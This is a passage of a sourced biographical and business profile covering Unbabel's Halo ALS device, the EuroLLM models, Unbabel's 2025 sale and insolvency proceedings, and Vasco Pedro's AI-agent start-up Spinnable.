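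Halo's more practical use was for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, including those needed for speech. Many patients communicate with an eye tracker, a camera that follows their gaze as they pick out letters on a screen. A team member explained in a talk, published as Mindstone's *Halo*, that this method is slow and that the camera needs recalibrating when the light changes.

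One Portuguese patient tried Halo in early 2023 and found it much better than eye trackers, according to A Mensagem. Wider tests began that autumn with the Champalimaud Foundation, a medical research centre in Lisbon. In May 2024 a patient named Luís, who could move only his facial muscles, answered questions on stage at the AI for Good Global Summit. He wore the sensors on a headband and selected replies with his eyebrow, and software spoke them in a copy of his voice made from old recordings. INESC-ID, one of Halo's research partners, reported in *Restoring Voices* that the device won a Portuguese innovation award that year.

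These cases show that at least some patients could use Halo and valued it, but not how well it works in general. The public accounts don't give the number of patients tested, how often the model offered a reply they wanted, or a measured comparison with eye trackers. In the Mindstone talk, the team member mentioned families using Halo but said the partner hospital in Porto didn't have it yet. A journalist from The Economist who saw it in use called it "a long way from perfect" but "astonishing".

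The team partly addressed the problem of the model choosing the words. A version for eye trackers lets the user edit a suggestion or write something new, and the software learns from the changes. Unbabel's translation business used its editors' corrections in much the same way.

Unbabel planned to spin Halo off at the end of 2024, according to a job advertisement on Buscojobs. In slides from February 2025, Farinha already called it a spin-off and suggested a subscription of €100 a month. If all of the estimated 70,000 ALS users in Europe and the United States subscribed, that would bring in €84 million a year. The plan was to expand later to other neurological disorders and then to "superhuman abilities" for the general public, which was Pedro's original idea. By September 2025 Halo was an independent start-up led by Dimas, who left Unbabel that month, according to ECO News' *Sale of Unbabel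 for “relatively low value” resulted in “total loss” for many investors* (2025).

### EuroLLM

EuroLLM is a set of language models that cover all 24 official EU languages and 11 others. *EuroLLM* (2024), a paper whose corresponding author worked at Unbabel, introduced the first model, which had 1.7 billion parameters. A 9-billion-parameter model followed, and the project launched one with 22 billion in December 2025, after Unbabel's sale. Several universities and companies took part, including Instituto Superior Técnico and the University of Edinburgh. EU research programmes and the PRR grant for the Center for Responsible AI funded the project, and EU-backed supercomputers provided the computing time.

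EuroLLM was trained from scratch, whereas Unbabel adapted TowerLLM from existing models. According to *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the largest model learned from about 4 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The builders used Unbabel's earlier work to prepare this text, discarding poor translations with a COMETKiwi model and translating some English documents with a Tower model. They also released the model, its web training data and their code, so other groups can check the work or build on it.

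The 22-billion-parameter model translates well for its size but has weaker general knowledge. These are average scores on EU languages, where higher is better.

| Model | General knowledge (MMMLU) | Translation (WMT24++) | Translation (WMT25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-22B | 65.6 | 83.9 | 80.9 |
| Apertus-70B (Swiss) | 61.7 | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B (American) | 68.2 | 74.3 | 57.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B (Google) | 75.8 | 84.0 | 83.9 |
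| Qwen-3-30B-A3B (Alibaba) | 80.6 | 82.2 | 77.9 |

EuroLLM, Apertus and OLMo are "fully open": their builders published the training data as well as the models. Google and Alibaba published only the models for Gemma and Qwen. EuroLLM is therefore a strong choice for anyone who needs a fully open model for European languages, but Gemma or Qwen would be better for someone who just wants the most capable model of about this size. The translation scores also come from a COMET model, so they may be biased in the same way as the TowerLLM tests.

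### Pedro's public and advisory roles

There is no documentary evidence that Pedro holds a public office or advisory post as of December 2026. As Unbabel's chief executive, he gave a keynote at CMU Portugal's 2022 symposium, when Unbabel was one of the programme's industrial partners. He also spoke in that role on a panel for the EU's European Digital Innovation Hubs Network about how the network should respond to AI.

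## The sale and insolvency of Unbabel, and the start of Spinnable

On 22 August 2025, TransPerfect announced that it had bought Unbabel but did not disclose the price. According to TransPerfect (2025), TowerLLM and COMET would become part of GlobalLink, its own translation software, and Pedro would stay to oversee the integration. Phil Shawe, TransPerfect's co-chief executive, said in Slator's *TransPerfect buys Unbabel* that Unbabel would become a division and that he had no plans to change how it handled its open-source models.

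Many of Unbabel's investors lost everything they had invested, and one of them sued, though Pedro called the sale a success. Less than seven months after the sale, a Lisbon court declared Unbabel's Portuguese company insolvent.

### Pedro's account and his forecast

Pedro gave his reasons for selling in ECO News' *US company TransPerfect acquires Unbabel*. He said the turning point was the late 2024 Web Summit, a large technology conference in Lisbon. Unbabel presented an internal study of AI translation there, and Pedro predicted that translation would no longer need humans in two or three years. He concluded that the industry was moving to AI faster than Unbabel could find customers, even by buying small agencies, so it needed a partner with a much bigger sales force. He said he chose TransPerfect, which he estimated had about $1.4 billion in annual revenue, after negotiating with "three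 or four potential buyers".

The forecast's deadline falls between late 2026 and late 2027. As of December 2026, it looks right for a lot of routine text, especially simple customer-service messages, but unproven for translation as a whole. A source told ECO News that Unbabel's customers were leaving for generative AI with no human step, which was much cheaper. General-purpose models were translating very well by 2025, when Gemini was in the top group for most language pairs at WMT. But this doesn't show that human translators are unnecessary for contracts or medicine leaflets, where a single mistake can be expensive and a customer may want a person to take responsibility.

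The forecast was particularly awkward for Unbabel, which sold a system that picks out the messages that need a human editor. If almost none do, customers have little reason to pay for that system and may as well use a general-purpose model directly.

### What the financial records show

Between June 2024 and June 2025, Unbabel's revenue fell 45.6% to €8.541 million, according to figures that ECO News obtained, which implies about €15.7 million before the fall. ECO News also gives operating losses, before interest, tax and similar items, of more than €12.5 million for the last quarter of 2024 and €4.3 million at the end of June 2025. The first loss is well above the later figure for annual revenue, so these may be running totals over a longer period. The losses shrank after Unbabel cut costs.

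Unbabel restructured twice, in October 2024 and January 2025, according to ECO News. The first came before the Web Summit, the moment Pedro called the turning point. Pedro attributed the cuts to AI, which was making companies more efficient and letting competitors lower their prices. He said the cuts weren't meant to make Unbabel more attractive to buyers.

Explorer Investments, whose funds had put €4 million into Unbabel since 2023, gave the clearest account from an investor. In a confidential report from June 2025, Explorer wrote that customers were replacing Unbabel with AI tools for simpler translations, especially in customer support, and that this had made it harder to complete a new funding round. In September it told its clients that Unbabel had failed to raise the money it needed to cover its losses and that the sale had returned nothing to any investor. ECO's sources said that a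 few investors got something back, possibly because they held a different class of shares.

Iberis Capital, which owned 10% of Unbabel, had been due to take part in the round. The Portuguese press reported that Iberis had learned of "unexpected liabilities", including tax debts and warrants (rights to buy shares later at a set price). Pedro replied that Unbabel had no significant liabilities, and that the story came from one investor's internal email and had been exaggerated.

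Pedro and Explorer agree that AI had changed the market but differ on how much choice Unbabel had. Both had reasons to favour their own version, because Pedro was about to work for the buyer and Explorer was explaining a loss to its clients. But Explorer's version fits the figures better, since a company with falling revenue and losses on this scale can't wait long for new money. Pedro's description is more reasonable if success means keeping the technology in use and most of the staff employed, and Explorer also said that the sale had saved most of the jobs. The sale was a bad outcome for investors in a company that had been valued at around €300 million at the start of the year.

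### Why the two Unbabel companies had different fates

Lusa's *Unbabel creditors approve closure, liquidation* (2026) reports that TransPerfect bought the assets of Unbabel Inc., the American parent. Pedro called the deal a "total acquisition", which may be a fair description of the business but is misleading about the companies that made it up.

A buyer of a company's shares gets the whole company, including its debts. A buyer of its assets can choose what it wants, such as software, brands and customer contracts, and usually leaves the debts with the seller. The seller can then pay its creditors as much as the proceeds allow.

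The Portuguese subsidiary, Unbabel Lda, was evidently not part of the sale. Pedro was still its manager in July 2026, almost a year later. By then it had no staff or business, but it still had creditors, and it was the company that had received the Portuguese recovery grant. The price and the full list of assets remain private, so the public can't work out how much the sale left for either company's creditors.

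### The loan and the lawsuit

Unbabel had borrowed from Silicon Valley Bank to buy EVS Translations and Bablic. The bank collapsed in March 2023, and Wuessen Lending, a Luxembourg finance company, later held the debt. By the time of the sale, Wuessen was Unbabel's senior secured creditor, meaning it was first in line for repayment, ahead of the shareholders, and could claim particular assets if Unbabel didn't pay. ECO News reported that Wuessen played a key role in the sale.

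On 23 December 2025, Buenavista Equity Partners, a Madrid fund that had invested in Unbabel, sued Unbabel, TransPerfect and Wuessen in Lisbon for €12.75 million. It brought a *pauliana* action, in which a creditor asks a court to undo a debtor's deal because the deal harmed creditors. A creditor could use this action, for example, if a debtor sold its main asset for far less than it was worth.

Buenavista argues that the price was far too low and made it hard to recover its investment. The low price alone doesn't show that Unbabel was undersold, because a fair price for a shrinking, loss-making company could also have left investors with nothing. But a secured lender may have little reason to hold out for the best price. A lender owed €5 million can be repaid in full by a quick sale at €6 million or a slower one at €20 million, while shareholders would much prefer the second. This is a general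 problem with secured debt and isn't evidence that Wuessen acted improperly.

Buenavista's status as a creditor is also disputed. Shareholders own part of a company, but the company doesn't normally owe them their investment back. Wuessen's representatives said in July 2026 that Buenavista was not a creditor of Unbabel, although Pedro Pidwell, the insolvency practitioner who administers the company for the court, had recognised Buenavista's claims.

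### Insolvency and the creditors' vote

Unbabel Lda asked the Lisbon court to declare it insolvent about two months after Buenavista sued, according to Lisboeta News' *Sued by investor, Unbabel files for insolvency* (2026). Essential Business' *Portuguese unicorn Unbabel declares bankruptcy but got €13.3 million from recovery funds* dates the request to February. The court granted the request on 10 March 2026. An insolvency ruling is a finding that a company can't pay its debts when they are due, and it puts the company's remaining property under court supervision.

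Essential Business wrote in another article that the lawsuit had forced Unbabel into insolvency. Given the timing, the suit plausibly contributed, but the company had already lost its business and staff. The same article places the suit in São Paulo, which is probably a mistake, because ECO News found it in the Lisbon court's listings.

The creditors present at a meeting on 2 July voted unanimously to close and liquidate the company, which means selling its remaining assets and dividing the money in an order set by law. Nobody had submitted a recovery plan. Unbabel Lda owed about €15.5 million, most of it to two Iberis funds.

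| Creditor | Claim | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Iberis Bluetech Fund III | €7.2 million | 46% |
| Iberis Bluetech Fund II | €4.2 million | 27% |
| Wuessen | €2.4 million | 15% |
| IAPMEI (contested) | €1.3 million | 8% |
| All others | about €0.4 million | 3% |

The last row is the total minus the claims Lusa lists. It is less than the €12.75 million Buenavista is suing for, so the total can't include that full amount, even though Pidwell recognised Buenavista's claims. Lusa doesn't explain how the Iberis funds became creditors as well as investors. One common way is a loan that can later convert into shares.

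The meeting also elected a creditors' committee, which oversees the practitioner's work. Iberis chairs it, and the other members are Portugal's Social Security Institute and Buenavista. Wuessen objected to Buenavista's seat, arguing that the fund's interests "are not aligned with those of the other creditors". Buenavista is suing Wuessen, which gives Wuessen its own reason to object.

When Pedro said in August 2025 that Unbabel had no significant liabilities, he was answering a question about tax debts and warrants. These debts may not contradict that statement, since most of the €15.5 million is owed to investors and a lender who presumably knew about their own claims. At the end of the meeting, Pedro thanked the investors who had believed in Unbabel for 12 years and said he had been "defeated by Artificial Intelligence". This is much closer to Explorer's explanation than to his own description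 of the sale a year earlier.

### The dispute over €1.3 million of public money

IAPMEI wants about €1.3 million of the recovery grant back. Lusa, citing the newspaper Jornal de Negócios, reported that Unbabel had done everything it promised under the grant, but its certified spending was lower than the contract had provided for, so it had to return the difference. Pidwell accepted the claim and classed IAPMEI as a preferential creditor, which by law is paid before ordinary creditors.

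Wuessen and Pedro asked the court to reject the claim, according to Jornal Económico's *Fundador e investidor na Unbabel querem impugnar crédito de 1,3 milhões* (2026). Wuessen argues that the debt doesn't exist, because IAPMEI never ordered Unbabel to return the money, opened a formal procedure or gave the company a hearing. Pedro argues that IAPMEI attached many documents without setting out the basic facts needed to establish a debt. He also says that IAPMEI approved all of Unbabel's expenses until the insolvency, and refused payment only afterwards, when it reassessed whether the project could continue.

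These objections mainly concern how IAPMEI made its claim. Even if they succeed, they wouldn't show that Unbabel had spent the full amount. Pedro says the company's projects were "mostly completed" or well advanced when it became insolvent, which is a weaker statement than Jornal de Negócios' report that Unbabel had met all its commitments.

The amount Unbabel owes is also unclear from the public figures. If the €1.3 million shortfall is measured against the €14.83 million grant, Unbabel was entitled to about €13.53 million. Mais Transparência's *Beneficiary form* (2026) records payments below that, so Unbabel would have nothing to return. If it received €14.1 million, as Lusa says, it would owe about €0.6 million. IAPMEI may have measured the shortfall against a larger project budget, or on some other basis, so its figure could still be right.

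Wuessen has a financial reason to object, even though its pledge over one of Unbabel's bank accounts should let it take the money there first. Suppose the account holds €1 million and Unbabel's other property sells for €1.5 million (both figures are invented). Wuessen takes the €1 million and is still owed €1.4 million. IAPMEI then takes €1.3 million of the €1.5 million, leaving €200,000 for Wuessen and the ordinary creditors to share, before costs. Without IAPMEI's claim, they would share the whole €1.5 million.

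Pedro gave a personal reason in his petition. If Unbabel's property doesn't cover the claim, he said, the authorities might try to collect the money from him as the company's manager, through a procedure called tax reversion. As of 6 July 2026, both objections were before the court, and no ruling had been reported on them or on Buenavista's suit.

### Spinnable

When Pedro sold Unbabel, he told ECO News that he would start another company, and he did so within three months. Spinnable (2025) announced its launch on 9 November 2025, at the start of that year's Web Summit. Pedro founded the company with Gil Coelho, Unbabel's former head of product, and Fábio Kepler, its former director of AI research. Spinnable raised about €2 million from investors led by the European fund HeartCore, according to ECO News' *Vasco Pedro, formerly of Unbabel, launches Spinnable*.

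Spinnable sells AI agents to small businesses as if they were staff. A customer chooses a role, such as executive assistant, customer-support agent or financial analyst, and describes the work. The agent communicates by email, WhatsApp or chat, and can use programs such as Google Sheets, Slack and Notion. It has its own memory for keeping information about the business from one task to the next.

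Pedro's own example of a suitable customer was a home-renovation business with five or six people. Suppose such a firm wants help with enquiries.

1. The owner creates an assistant and gives it a separate email account, so it doesn't work from the owner's inbox.
2. She shares the calendar and price list with that account, but not the payroll or bank details.
3. A customer writes to ask about a new bathroom. The agent checks the calendar, proposes a visit and gives a rough price.
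4. The owner tells it that jobs outside Lisbon cost €100 more for travel. The agent stores this and should include it in later estimates.

The most concrete safeguard Pedro described is giving the agent its own account. He said that if he gave ChatGPT access to his Gmail, it could do everything there that he could, whereas an agent with its own account can reach only what that account can. This limits the damage from a mistake or a malicious message, but the agent can still give wrong answers, and the renovation firm's assistant could still quote €2,000 for a €12,000 bathroom.

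Pedro relied mostly on supervision to address that problem. He compared a new agent to an intern who needs training and feedback, and advised customers not to give agents too much responsibility or, for now, a credit card. Spinnable would also admit customers gradually from a waiting list and watch how the agents behaved. This was sensible advice for a new product, but it leaves much of the checking to small firms that want an agent because they are short of time. Pedro didn't describe an equivalent of Unbabel's quality-estimation model for Spinnable, and one would be harder to build because an agent's tasks vary much more than translations do.

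Spinnable also calls its agents "accountable". An agent can keep a record of what it did, but the owner still has to deal with a customer who was given the wrong price.

#### Customers and progress

In November 2025, Pedro said the company had five human employees and ten AI agents. He expected that within a year a significant number of businesses would be using the agents to grow, and his main goal was profitability. He planned to raise "serious capital" only after finding a product that people wanted and would pay for. "Product market fit is the only thing that matters, everything else is kidzania", he said, referring to a chain of theme parks where children play at having jobs. This approach is more cautious than Unbabel's.

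There is little public evidence of how far Spinnable has got. At its launch it reported pilots with customers in Europe and North America but didn't name them. *HIRE YOUR AI TEAM IN MINUTES*, an undated 351 Portuguese Startup Association page for an online demonstration by Coelho, advertises a working agent in under two minutes, which suggests the product had moved beyond the waiting list. *What is Spinnable AI?*, a page in the software directory TrustRadius, describes the roles on offer but has no customer reviews. Spinnable's revenue, number of paying customers and error rates aren't public, so the company is the only source for claims about how well its agents work.

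### Pedro's views on AI and work

At the launch, Pedro predicted that every company would employ both humans and AI within five years. He argued that small businesses were falling behind because they couldn't afford specialists to set up AI for them. Spinnable's announcement supports this with a Wells Fargo analysis in which productivity rose 5.5% at large companies after ChatGPT's release and fell 12.3% at small ones. The timing alone doesn't show that AI caused the gap, because interest rates and other costs also changed in those years and may affect small firms differently.

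He was less confident about what would happen to jobs. In the ECO interview, he said AI would make it easier to start a company and could let companies offer their employees better conditions. But he also expected each company to employ fewer people, and asked how that would work in practice. Total employment would depend on how many new companies appear. If ten firms each shrank from 100 employees to 40, it would take 15 new firms of 40 people to replace the 600 lost jobs. Even then, the new jobs might need different skills or be in different places.

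Pedro therefore called on political leaders to work out a "new social contract". He thought a good outcome in ten years was easy to imagine, but that the transition would be hard, when people hear that a company will hire an agent and wonder how they will stay relevant. He didn't propose specific policies, such as taxes, retraining or income support.

He did suggest one way that AI could help older workers. He argued that each generation since the industrial revolution has had an advantage over the last because it knew the new technology better. If people can direct software by talking to it, knowing the tools matters less and knowing the work matters more. An experienced builder who has never learned to use a spreadsheet could ask an agent to prepare an estimate and notice at once if the price was too low. This is plausible for people who already run a business or have a secure job, but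 less reassuring for beginners, who often get their experience from the routine tasks that Spinnable offers to take over.
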